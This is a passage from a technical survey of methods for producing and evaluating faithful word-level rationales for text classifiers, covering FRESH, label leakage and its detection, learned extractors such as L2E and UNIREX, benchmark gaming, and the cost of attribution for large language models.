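| Amazon, no faithfulness training | 0.076 | 0.224 | 91.13 ± 0.28 |
| Amazon, AA-F | 0.130 | 0.073 | 77.90 ± 13.12 |
| Amazon, random words | 0.120 | 0.286 | 81.52 ± 6.95 |

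AA-F lost less than one point of accuracy on SST, the original dataset, but about 13 on Amazon reviews, with large differences between runs. Checking accuracy only on SST would therefore miss most of the drop. The classifier trained on random words also lost accuracy, so the training losses seem to be responsible, not just the choice of words. AA-F's lead over random words in comprehensiveness almost disappeared on both sets of reviews, but its lead in sufficiency remained large.

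### Building explanations into training from the start

*SaliencyDecor* (2026) tries to make networks more interpretable by decorrelating their features, so that the features carry less overlapping information. It builds on earlier work, including saliency-guided training and two later masking methods from 2024.

Madsen and colleagues build interpretability into the training of a whole language model, Steerling-8B, instead of adding a penalty to a finished design. The model is trained on masked text, which makes masks a natural baseline for it. This training uses an ordinary prediction loss, so it needs no second derivatives. A separate module, with 4 per cent of the parameters, passes information through human-readable concepts before the model produces its output.

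The developers trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion that included more code and mathematics. They report that its average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests on models of different sizes, adding the concept module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Their interpretability measures also improved with scale, but these measure how well the model predicts and separates concepts, so they aren't evidence that its word-level rationales became more faithful.

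## Classifiers that see only the extracted words

With AA-F, the classifier still reads the whole text, so its rationale can omit words that it relied on. FRESH, the method that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2020, hides the other words from the classifier that makes the prediction:

1. Train a classifier on full texts, and use it to score every token with an attribution algorithm or any other measure of importance.
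2. Keep the top-scoring tokens, or the contiguous span with the highest total score, and delete the rest.
3. Train another classifier on the shortened texts, with the original labels.

At test time, a new text goes through the same scoring and cutting before the rationale-only classifier labels it. If only "wonderful ending" is left from the invented review, the classifier has to label the review from those two words.

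Jain and colleagues call such rationales faithful by construction, because a classifier can't have used words it never received. This holds even if the scores used to select the words are random. Jain and colleagues could therefore use attention weights without first settling whether attention explains anything.

Earlier methods trained the selector and the classifier jointly, which is less stable. On SST, the F1 of one such method ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 over five runs, while FRESH with attention scores and contiguous rationales stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

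### Accuracy with most of the text missing

Jain and colleagues set the rationale length to the average length of the human rationales, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, or to 20 per cent for datasets that have none. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The attention scores are the weights from BERT's classification token to the other tokens in the second-to-last layer.

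| Dataset | Share kept | Tokens kept, roughly | Full text | Gradient, contiguous | Gradient, top k | Attention, contiguous | Attention, top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 20% | 6 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 35 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 59 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
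| Film reviews | 30% | 218 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Jain and colleagues' conclusion that FRESH performs nearly as well as the full-text model holds for the long texts but not for SST, where about three tokens remain. On SST, the best version loses 9 points and the gradient versions lose at least 20.

Attention did better than gradients on SST, AG News and Evidence Inference, and worse on MultiRC. The table only measures how well another model can predict the label from the selected words, so it doesn't show which scores explained the full-text classifier more faithfully.

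The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on randomly chosen words. Jain and colleagues did include random rationales when they asked people to guess the labels. People shown a random contiguous 30 per cent of a film review were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for FRESH's contiguous rationales and 99 per cent for human ones. Much of the accuracy on long reviews may therefore not depend on careful selection.

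### Integrated Gradients as the selector

Chan and colleagues tested FRESH with three-step Integrated Gradients as the selector and gave the selected words directly to the rationale-only classifier. In this table, "ordinary" means a full-text classifier explained with the same three-step scores. Task performance is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, FRESH | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, FRESH | Task score, ordinary | Task score, FRESH |
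|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 | 0.219 | 0.258 | 0.000 | 93.81 | 78.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.134 | 0.234 | 0.219 | 0.000 | 95.33 | 94.00 |
| CoS-E | 0.216 | 0.037 | 0.378 | 0.000 | 63.56 | 24.81 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.222 | 0.000 | 69.80 | 64.47 |
| e-SNLI | 0.308 | 0.120 | 0.414 | 0.000 | 90.78 | 72.92 |

The sufficiency scores are perfect because the rationale is the classifier's whole input, which makes p(x) and p(r) equal and their difference zero. This design doesn't determine comprehensiveness, which fell on CoS-E and e-SNLI.

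Chan and colleagues rescale each of the two measures so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average them. FRESH beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on this combined score for all five datasets. However, a classifier can score well on faithfulness even if it has learned almost nothing. On CoS-E, FRESH scored slightly higher than AA-F (0.546 against 0.538), although its accuracy was close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers.

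The lost accuracy may come partly from using only three steps and partly from keeping scattered words instead of a contiguous span. Chan and colleagues report FRESH only with three steps and top-k selection, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The faithfulness guarantee covers only the classifier that sees just the extracted words. An auditor cannot rely on it to explain why the full-text classifier rejected an application, because the two models may rely on different words or make different predictions. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the rationale-only classifier and accept its lower accuracy.

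The guarantee also doesn't show which of the selected words mattered. A film-review rationale has about 218 tokens, and the classifier may have used only five of them. Even a selector that keeps the entire text is faithful by construction. One could rank the selected words by running Integrated Gradients on the rationale-only classifier, but this brings back all the doubts about attribution. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't shorten a rationale further or reveal why the selector chose it or how the classifier used it.

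On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, FRESH cuts only the passage, so the classifier also receives the complete question and, for MultiRC, the proposed answer. A prediction could depend on these alone, without using the highlighted passage.

### When the selection gives away the label

A more serious problem is that the choice of words can itself reveal the label. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe reviews that begin "My day was terrible, but the movie was" and end with either "good" or "not great". Suppose that both endings are equally common, and that an attribution algorithm keeps the word or phrase with the highest score for the predicted class:

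| Ending | Full-text prediction | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| good | positive | good |
| not great | negative | terrible |

In the second review, the algorithm keeps "terrible" because the full-text classifier associates it with bad reviews more strongly than it does "not great". But "terrible" describes the reviewer's day and occurs in both reviews, so the word alone gives no information about the film. The selector keeps it only when the review is negative, so the rationale-only classifier learns that "terrible" means negative and is always right. That classifier uses only "terrible", as guaranteed, but "not great" decided the label, and the reader never sees those words.

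Puli and colleagues say that a selection encodes the label when:

P(label | these words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | these words)

For "terrible", the probability of a negative label is 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines label leakage similarly, and also defines feature leakage, where the selection reveals something about the words left out.

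An attribution algorithm isn't trained to send such signals, but it can do so when its signed scores depend on the predicted class. Ranking words by the norm of their gradients prevents this in a two-class model, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients differ only in sign and have the same norm. The selection still depends on the deleted words, so other leaks remain possible. Leakage may also be stronger in training than in use, because the full-text classifier has already learned the labels of the texts it is scoring.

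Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use the term "Trojan explanations" for rationales that carry information in ways a reader wouldn't expect. They tested for such rationales by training a network to predict a model's decisions from the pattern of kept and deleted positions, without any words.

| Dataset | Guessing | Pattern from FRESH |
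|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 35.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.0 | 11.1 |

On most of these datasets, jointly trained selectors leaked more, and one scored 69.1 on IMDB. For FRESH, the evidence of leakage is weaker than it appears in the table. The pattern also reveals the length of the text, which may be related to its label. On Evidence Inference, always choosing the most common label might do as well, since it accounts for 39 per cent of the test items in the version Jain and colleagues used. Jacovi and Goldberg say the results don't prove that the classifier uses the pattern, only that nothing prevents it from doing so.

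Human rationales can also leak the label. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports accuracy near 100 per cent for a model that received only the words people had marked in e-SNLI, and gives leakage as the probable cause. People who know the label when they mark evidence may choose different kinds of words for different labels.

### Detecting leakage

The FRESH paper's defence is that the method trains the two classifiers separately, so the selector is never rewarded for passing on the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a jointly trained selector that picked a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, which let the classifier trained with it identify the digit with 96 per cent accuracy. But separate training doesn't stop a classifier from learning a signal that is already in the selections.

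Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, which trains an independent evaluator on inputs with randomly chosen features missing. Random deletions carry no information about the label, so the evaluator must learn from the remaining features themselves. In the example above, "terrible" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the evaluator would give each label a probability of 0.5. The rationale-only classifier always predicts the correct label from the same word, and comparing the two results reveals the leak.

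EVAL-X keeps each feature with probability one half during training, which makes it poorly suited to evaluating short rationales. A 17-word sentence would keep three words or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time, so the training data would rarely include texts as short as FRESH's SST rationales. Deleting more words during training would make the evaluator better suited to them.

Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't leak, but show that EVAL-X can fail when rationales have to be short. Let a, b and c be coin flips with values 0 or 1. The label matches a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 when c is 0. One selector keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so c determines the choice but stays hidden.

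The evaluator doesn't know c, so it gives the label that matches the kept value a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The EVAL-X score is the average log-probability of the true label:

0.9 × ln(0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.3) ≈ −0.44

A selector that always keeps c leaks nothing, but c alone doesn't predict the label, so its score is ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69. EVAL-X therefore gives a higher score to the selector that leaks.

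Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, ranks every selector that doesn't leak above every selector that does. It relies on a measure of how much the choice of words reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. They used it to find leakage in rationales that a language model had written for film reviews. But a selector that always keeps the first word doesn't leak, so STRIPE-X would rank it above a mostly informative selector that leaks slightly. This makes STRIPE-X better suited to checking for leakage than to choosing an attribution algorithm.

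Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose reversing the order, which they call predict-select-verify. The model first classifies the full text. As *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes it, the selector then adds words to the rationale until those words alone produce the same prediction. This preserves the full-text accuracy and presents the rationale only as evidence for the decision. However, the rationale is no longer faithful by construction, and "terrible" would still pass the check, because the word alone would probably lead to a negative prediction.

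### The cost of attributing a training set

FRESH needs scores for every training text before it can train the rationale-only classifier. With N texts and m steps of Integrated Gradients, this takes N × m forward and backward passes.

| Dataset | Training texts | Passes with 3 steps | Passes with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,600 | 4,800 | 80,000 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 5,789 | 17,367 | 289,450 |
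| SST | 6,920 | 20,760 | 346,000 |
| MultiRC | 24,029 | 72,087 | 1,201,450 |
| AG News | 102,000 | 306,000 | 5,100,000 |
| e-SNLI | 549,309 | 1,647,927 | 27,465,450 |

Jain and colleagues trained each classifier for 20 epochs, which takes 20 forward and backward passes per text. Attribution with 50 steps takes 50 passes per text, but each needs only about two thirds of the computation of a training pass, so the attributions take about 1.7 times as much computation as training the classifier. A plain gradient needs only one pass per text, which adds about 3 per cent to the computation used for training.

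If Chan and colleagues' times are in seconds, 50 steps would take about 11 minutes for the SST training set. FRESH does this work once, whereas AA-F repeats it in every epoch. A developer who saves the scores can also reuse them to try other rationale lengths, though each length needs a newly trained classifier. FRESH also saves computation because it doesn't have the extra training parameters of the joint method Jain and colleagues compared it with, for which they searched over 20 settings.

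Once deployed, FRESH must compute attributions for every prediction. An ordinary classifier needs only one forward pass to answer, and its developer can compute rationales just for the predictions someone asks about. FRESH with 50 steps needs computation equivalent to about 100 forward passes before the rationale-only classifier can start. Jain and colleagues also trained a model to predict which tokens the cutting rule would keep, which avoids computing attributions for new texts. This model didn't improve accuracy on its own, but adding human-marked words to its training helped slightly on Evidence Inference.

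## Extractors trained to replace the attribution rule

A learned extractor scores every token in one forward pass. The model that Jain and colleagues trained to predict which tokens FRESH would keep is one example. Developers can train an extractor to copy the scores of a compute-heavy attribution method, a form of distillation. They can also train it together with the task model, using losses that reward the properties they want in a rationale.

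### Copying an expensive method

Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, trained four extractors by distillation:

1. Run the expensive method on the classifier's training texts and save the scores. Two extractors copied Integrated Gradients with 20 or 25 steps, and two copied Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders of the tokens.
2. Copy the classifier's encoder, the layers that turn tokens into vectors, and add a new output layer that gives one score per position.
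3. Train this copy to minimise the mean squared error between its scores and the saved ones.

The procedure needs no human labels, because the saved scores explain whichever class the classifier predicted.

Using fewer steps also saves computation, so the researchers measured how far the scores from fewer steps and from the extractor were from the saved scores. For a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, Integrated Gradients needed more than 5 steps to get closer to the 20-step scores than the extractor did. For RoBERTa on AG News, it needed 18 of the 25 steps. The Shapley extractors did better still. On PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, the extractor was closer to the saved scores than an estimate from 19 random orders.

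The extractor receives only the text, not the classifier's gradients. In a positive review that described the actor Errol Flynn as "tormented", the extractor gave that word a strongly negative score, although Integrated Gradients had not highlighted it. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that extractors learn general patterns, which sometimes outweigh the particular text. If so, an extractor will be least reliable when the classifier reacts to a text in an unusual way, and developers are often looking for such cases.

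Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Explain*, avoid training on the exact scores, because some attribution methods give different numbers each time they run. Their method, L2E, uses a small transformer that receives the text and the predicted label. It has two alternative losses. The ranking loss compares every pair of tokens:

ranking loss = −Σ log(e^vₖ / (e^vᵢ + e^vⱼ))

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the extractor's scores for the two tokens, and k is whichever token had the larger absolute score under the original method. If the original scores are 0.50 for "wonderful" and −0.45 for "slow", the extractor should rank "wonderful" higher. Extractor scores of 2 for "wonderful" and 1 for "slow" give a loss of 0.31 for this pair, and reversing them gives 1.31.

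A text of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs of tokens, so the researchers recommend a labelling loss for long texts. This loss trains the extractor to predict which of five classes each token belongs to, from "high negative" to "high positive". The average positive and average negative scores serve as boundaries. In "this is a great movie", where "great" scores 0.90 and the other positive words score 0.06 or less, the average positive score is about 0.25, so only "great" counts as "high positive".

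Situ and colleagues trained L2E to copy six attribution methods, not including Integrated Gradients. They gave the classifier only the top 30 per cent of words and checked whether its prediction stayed the same. The table shows how often it did, as a percentage, for four of the methods with the ranking loss. "Match" is how often the classifier made the same prediction from L2E's words as from the original method's.

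| Method copied | AG News, original | AG News, L2E | AG News, match | SST, original | SST, L2E | SST, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 94 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 83 | 85 |
| Gradient | 89 | 91 | 85 | 73 | 66 | 73 |
| LIME | 100 | 96 | 96 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
| Kernel SHAP | 79 | 89 | 80 | 34 | 70 | 58 |

Random words scored 60 on AG News and 37 on SST, so L2E selected informative words. But the match columns measure agreement between predictions, and two rationales that share no words could still lead to the same prediction. Situ and colleagues did not measure agreement on individual words because the original method may itself be unfaithful.

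L2E did much better than Kernel SHAP, the method it was trained to imitate. On SST, Kernel SHAP did no better than random words. It estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations, and *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found these estimates very noisy. With 200 samples per review, two runs on the same Yelp reviews had a rank correlation of only 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes.

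An extractor can't predict random noise, so it learns whatever is consistent across many texts. This probably explains L2E's advantage over Kernel SHAP. It also qualifies Schwarzenberg and colleagues' claim that an extractor can be no more faithful than the method it copies, since an extractor can improve on a noisy method.

Yang and colleagues trained an extractor to predict Shapley values and found that 5,000 training texts were enough. The extractor took less than 50 milliseconds per review, compared with 3.47 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 200 samples. L2E was 5 to 75,000 times faster than the methods it copied.

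Yang and colleagues also found that a small mean squared error doesn't guarantee a similar ranking. With 25 samples, the error between Kernel SHAP runs rounded to 0.00, but their rank correlation was only 0.04. When all the scores are close to zero, even reversing their order adds little error. Schwarzenberg and colleagues' error measurements therefore don't show that their extractors would select the same top words as the original methods.

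### Training the extractor with the classifier

Distillation leaves the classifier unchanged, but UNIREX, the framework by Chan and colleagues, trains the extractor and the classifier together:

total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses are the same as in AA-F, the variant that uses Integrated Gradients. The plausibility loss trains the extractor to predict whether people marked each token. If people marked "ending" and the extractor predicted a 0.2 probability that they had, the loss for that token is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61.

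The classifier and the extractor have separate encoders in one design and share an encoder, with separate output layers, in the other. The table shows which losses update each part.

| Part | Separate encoders | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's encoder | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | All four |
| Classifier's output layer | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
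| Extractor's encoder | Plausibility | All four (same encoder as the classifier) |
| Extractor's output layer | Plausibility | Plausibility |

The top-k rule blocks the gradient, so when the extractor and classifier have separate encoders, the faithfulness losses don't train the extractor. The extractor learns only which words people mark, and the faithfulness losses train the classifier to depend on those words. When the two share an encoder, the faithfulness losses also change the vectors the extractor uses to compute its scores.

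These are the results on SST, with standard deviations after ± and times per sentence, probably in seconds.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 0.265 ± 0.017 | 0.199 ± 0.040 | 57.70 | 93.81 | 0.0954 |
| Separate encoders, no faithfulness losses | 0.142 ± 0.008 | 0.255 ± 0.007 | 84.35 | 94.86 | – |
| Separate encoders, all losses | 0.319 ± 0.090 | 0.167 ± 0.036 | 85.80 | 93.81 | 0.00085 |
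| Shared encoder, all losses | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 | 82.55 | 93.68 | 0.00088 |

With separate encoders, extraction is about 112 times faster than 50-step Integrated Gradients, and accuracy is the same. The extractor's lead in comprehensiveness is smaller than the variation between training runs. Its AUPRC is much higher, but the comparison is unfair because the extractor was trained on human-marked words and Integrated Gradients wasn't. The extractor's AUPRC was still around 75 when only 0.5 per cent of the SST training set, about 35 sentences, was annotated.

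Adding the faithfulness losses raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319, although the extractor's own loss stayed the same and its agreement with people hardly changed. So the improvement must come mainly from the classifier.

The classifier trained with a separate extractor also transferred to other datasets better than the AA-F classifier. It scored 89.35 per cent on Amazon reviews without retraining, about 2 points below an ordinary classifier, whereas AA-F lost about 13 points.

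Chan and colleagues also used L2E to copy three-step Integrated Gradients, but those results look wrong. On SST, comprehensiveness was 0.012 and sufficiency 0.009, which would mean that the classifier's confidence hardly changed when it lost the rationale or when it saw only the rationale. The other four datasets show the same pattern. An evaluation error seems more likely than a classifier that responds this way.

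### Where the 32.9 per cent comes from

Chan and colleagues report that their best design beat the strongest baseline by an average of 32.9 per cent over five datasets. The figure refers to a composite score, the mean of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. They rescale every measure from 0 to 1, as in the FRESH comparison, and average AUPRC with token F1 for plausibility. With separate encoders on SST, the three scores are 0.756 for faithfulness, 1.000 for plausibility and 0.935 for task performance, so the composite is 0.897. Because the scores are relative to the methods compared, adding a very bad method would raise most of the others' scores.

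The table shows the paper's scores averaged over the five datasets. A2R+P is the strongest baseline that also trains on human-marked words. As in FRESH, its classifier receives only the selected words.

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task performance | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 3 steps | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| AA-F (Integrated Gradients with faithfulness training) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
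| A2R+P | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Separate encoders, all losses | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Shared encoder, all losses | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The 32.9 per cent gain is the difference between 0.82 and 0.62 as a share of the lower score. All of it comes from task performance, because A2R+P scored higher on faithfulness and about the same on plausibility. AA-F also scored higher on faithfulness than either learned extractor. On average, replacing Integrated Gradients with a learned extractor made the rationales much more plausible but less faithful by the paper's measures.

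Chan and colleagues also tested plausibility with five annotators and 50 SST sentences. The annotators saw sentences with highlighted words and guessed the model's prediction. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time with the separate-encoder extractor, 72.0 per cent with Integrated Gradients trained on all the losses, and 41.2 per cent with A2R+P. With human highlights, they guessed the true label 81.2 per cent of the time. They then rated how well the highlights fitted the prediction, from 1 to 5. The separate-encoder extractor averaged 3.96 and human highlights 4.00.

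However, annotators identified the true label 92.0 per cent of the time without any highlights, so highlighting didn't help them on these short sentences. The human highlights seem to have made the task harder. Agreement between annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.25 for the guesses and 0.16 for the ratings.

### When an extractor pays for itself

An extractor saves time on every explanation, but someone first has to compute the scores it learns from and train it. Let N be the number of training texts, c the time the expensive method takes per text, e the time the extractor takes per text, and T the time needed to train it. The two options take the same total time after this many explanations:

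break-even = (N × c + T) / (c − e)

When e is very small, this is about N + T/c. An extractor that copies another method therefore can't pay for itself until it has explained more texts than it trained on. Schwarzenberg and colleagues published the running times needed for an estimate:

| Classifier and data | Method copied | Computing the scores | Training the extractor | Expensive method, per text | Break-even |
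|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | Integrated Gradients | 6.4 hours | under 4 hours | 1.05 s | 36,000 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | Integrated Gradients | 31 hours | under 2.3 hours | 1.07 s | 115,000 |
| ELECTRA, PAWS | Shapley values | 126 hours | under 1 hour | 8.1 s | 57,000 |
| XLNet, SNLI | Shapley values | 600 hours | under 7 hours | 17.4 s | 126,000 |

The paper argues that the time saved quickly exceeds the time spent on training. But on IMDB, the extractor has to produce about 14,000 explanations to make up for its training time, or 36,000 if the time spent computing the scores is included. These estimates are rough because some of the times come from different GPUs. The reported speed-ups, about 60-fold on IMDB and 1,400-fold on SNLI, are also exaggerated because the researchers ran the slower methods on one text at a time but ran the extractors on batches.

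Using only 5,000 texts, as Yang and colleagues did, would lower the break-even point, provided the scores are reliable. In their tests, Shapley estimates from 25 random orders were fairly stable but took 184 seconds per review, or about 255 hours for 5,000 reviews. A developer replacing Kernel SHAP with 200 samples would need about 270,000 explanations to recover that time.

UNIREX computes no attributions in advance, but its training takes more computation. For five rationale lengths, the classifier processes the full text, five rationales and five remainders. Each rationale and its remainder add up to one full text, so the classifier does about six texts' worth of computation, and the extractor adds one more. On SST, the extractor would have to produce about 13,000 explanations before the computation saved over 50-step Integrated Gradients matched that used in one ten-epoch training run.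 Chan and colleagues tried three values for each of three loss weights. Training all 27 combinations would raise the number of explanations needed to about 350,000, not counting the work of human annotation.

A company that explains every prediction could reach these numbers quickly, but a researcher who inspects a few hundred texts never would. The extractor also needs further training if the classifier changes. *Lifelong Explainer for Lifelong Learners* (2021) addresses this by continuing to train the extractor as the classifier takes on new tasks, and by replaying old examples to preserve the extractor's performance on earlier tasks.

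Newer methods still aim to reduce computation. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) proposes explaining text classifiers based on large language models without the repeated changes to the input that make LIME and SHAP computationally intensive.

### The case for a fixed formula

Integrated Gradients can explain the model that a company already uses, whereas UNIREX would produce a different model. Distillation also keeps the existing model but needs a large set of suitable texts. Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested their extractors only on texts like those used in training, and give no guarantee for other kinds of text.

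The formula also satisfies its axioms, so a word that the classifier ignores completely gets a score of zero. An extractor trained on human annotations may still highlight an ignored word such as "wonderful", because people usually mark it. It would probably also miss a planted shortcut such as the meaningless token "#0", even if that token decided every prediction, because people wouldn't mark it. A distilled extractor could learn to highlight "#0", but only if the token appeared often enough in its training texts.

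Integrated Gradients has a built-in check on its approximation, the convergence gap, but a learned extractor does not. A developer can instead compare the extractor's scores with those of the original method on a sample of texts. At about one second per review, checking 500 IMDB reviews would take under ten minutes.

These properties don't guarantee a faithful ranking, as the "not good" example showed, and a good extractor may be more useful than three-step Integrated Gradients. Schwarzenberg and colleagues advise against learned extractors where an explanation must have guaranteed properties. They suggest using them for tasks such as showing people which words of a query a search engine probably considered relevant. Chan and colleagues prefer a learned extractor when some human annotations are available and the explanation should be both faithful and plausible. Otherwise, UNIREX can use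 a fixed formula.

### Higher scores without better rationales

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a model can improve its comprehensiveness and sufficiency without giving better explanations. Shortened texts are easy to tell apart from complete ones, so the researchers added a second BERT model as a detector:

1. If the text looks complete, the original classifier makes the prediction as usual.
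2. If it looks like a rationale for "positive", the system gives "positive" a probability of 1.
3. If it looks like the remainder after someone removed a rationale for "positive", the system gives "positive" a probability of 0.

The same rules apply to every other class. Predictions and rationales for complete texts stay almost the same, but the scores change considerably. The rationales here contain the top 10 per cent of tokens. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, so the table converts it to the definition used so far, where lower is better. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

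| Dataset and rationale | Comprehensiveness, before | Comprehensiveness, after | Sufficiency, before | Sufficiency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| MultiRC, random words | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

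Sufficiency changed less on film reviews because the original classifier was already confident when given only the rationale. With the detector, random words scored far higher on comprehensiveness than any real attribution method did without it.

Hsia and colleagues also found ways to score well on EVAL-X without faithful rationales. Jethani and colleagues had designed this independent evaluator to detect rationales that merely encode the label. For film reviews, Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's predicted label and selected the ten words most typical of that label in the training data. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5 per cent, and EVAL-X's accuracy from these words alone was 83.7 per cent. They counted a drop of up to 10 per cent as a pass, so the method passed even though its choice of words did not depend on how the classifier had reached its prediction.

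Such a detector has to be built deliberately, so the result matters less when researchers compare attribution algorithms on one ordinary classifier. That classifier was not trained to recognise shortened texts, although it may still respond to them in odd ways. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark should nevertheless hold up when people try to score well on it, because its purpose is to encourage them to try.

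The problem is more serious for UNIREX, because training directly rewards the classifier for responding differently to rationales and remainders. The classifier could learn to recognise the two without a separate detector, and the combined loss does not distinguish this from relying more on the selected words. One of Chan and colleagues' experiments fits this concern. When they trained the shared-encoder model on SST without the sufficiency loss, comprehensiveness rose to 0.350, the highest in that set of experiments, but sufficiency was 0.310, worse than the 0.258 for three-step Integrated Gradients on an ordinary classifier. The model had probably become less confident whenever any words were missing, like the classifier trained on random words. Adding the sufficiency loss improved sufficiency to 0.113, but a classifier that had learned to recognise rationales would improve in the same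 way.

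## Attribution for text generated by large language models

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a large language model makes one for every token it generates. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and repeats this with the longer text. An attribution algorithm can treat each prediction as a classification and score all the earlier tokens, including those the model has already generated.

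A 500-token answer therefore contains 500 predictions to explain. The table gives the number of forward and backward passes for different levels of detail, assuming the answer has 20 sentences.

| What gets its own set of scores | Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | One gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 500 tokens | 25,000 | 500 |
| Each of the 20 sentences | 1,000 | 20 |
| The whole answer | 50 | 1 |

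These models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so a program can get all 500 predictions from one forward pass over the finished text and start 500 backward passes from it. This reduces Integrated Gradients to 50 forward passes, but it still needs 25,000 backward passes. Generating the answer took only about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the finished text, because the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them.

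*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports the time needed to explain one-word verdicts on IMDB reviews by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each review took 0.63 seconds with Input × Gradient and 6.45 seconds with 16-step Integrated Gradients. At those rates, explaining every token of a 500-token answer would take about 5 minutes with Input × Gradient and 54 minutes with 16-step Integrated Gradients, or nearly three hours with 50 steps.

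One can score the input words against the whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and taking the gradient of the sum. The resulting scores don't show which output words each input word affected. Suppose the prompt describes "a slow film with a wonderful ending" and the model writes "Dull start, moving finish". If "wonderful" adds 2 to the log-probability of "moving" and subtracts 1.5 from that of "dull", its score for the whole answer is only 0.5, although it strongly affected both words. Scoring one sentence at a time keeps some of this detail, but effects can still cancel within a sentence.

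### Memory for long prompts

Prompts can be many thousands of tokens long, which makes the memory problem much worse than it was for BERT. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 sets of attention weights each. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this comes to about 69 billion attention weights, or 137 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

A program can avoid storing the attention weights by recomputing them during the backward pass. It can also store only the vector that enters each layer, which has 4,096 numbers per token, and recompute everything else. These vectors take about 2 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens and 34 gigabytes for the model's maximum of 131,072, on top of 16 gigabytes for the model itself. The recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass to every backward pass.

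Long prompts leave less memory for running the steps of Integrated Gradients in batches. Huang and Chan ran their 16 steps in batches of eight on a 48-gigabyte GPU, and describe the setting as a compromise between stable scores and memory use.

### Three scores from a single backward pass

*Jacobian Scopes* proposes three scores that each take one backward pass per predicted token. The model's last layer produces a vector y, and multiplying y by a matrix W gives the raw score of every word in the vocabulary. Each Scope picks a direction v, computes the single number v · y, and takes the length of that number's gradient at every input token:

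influence of token t = ‖∇ₜ (v · y)‖

The three Scopes differ only in the direction:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of W that belongs to one chosen word. The number v · y is then the raw score of that word, so this is the ordinary gradient norm.
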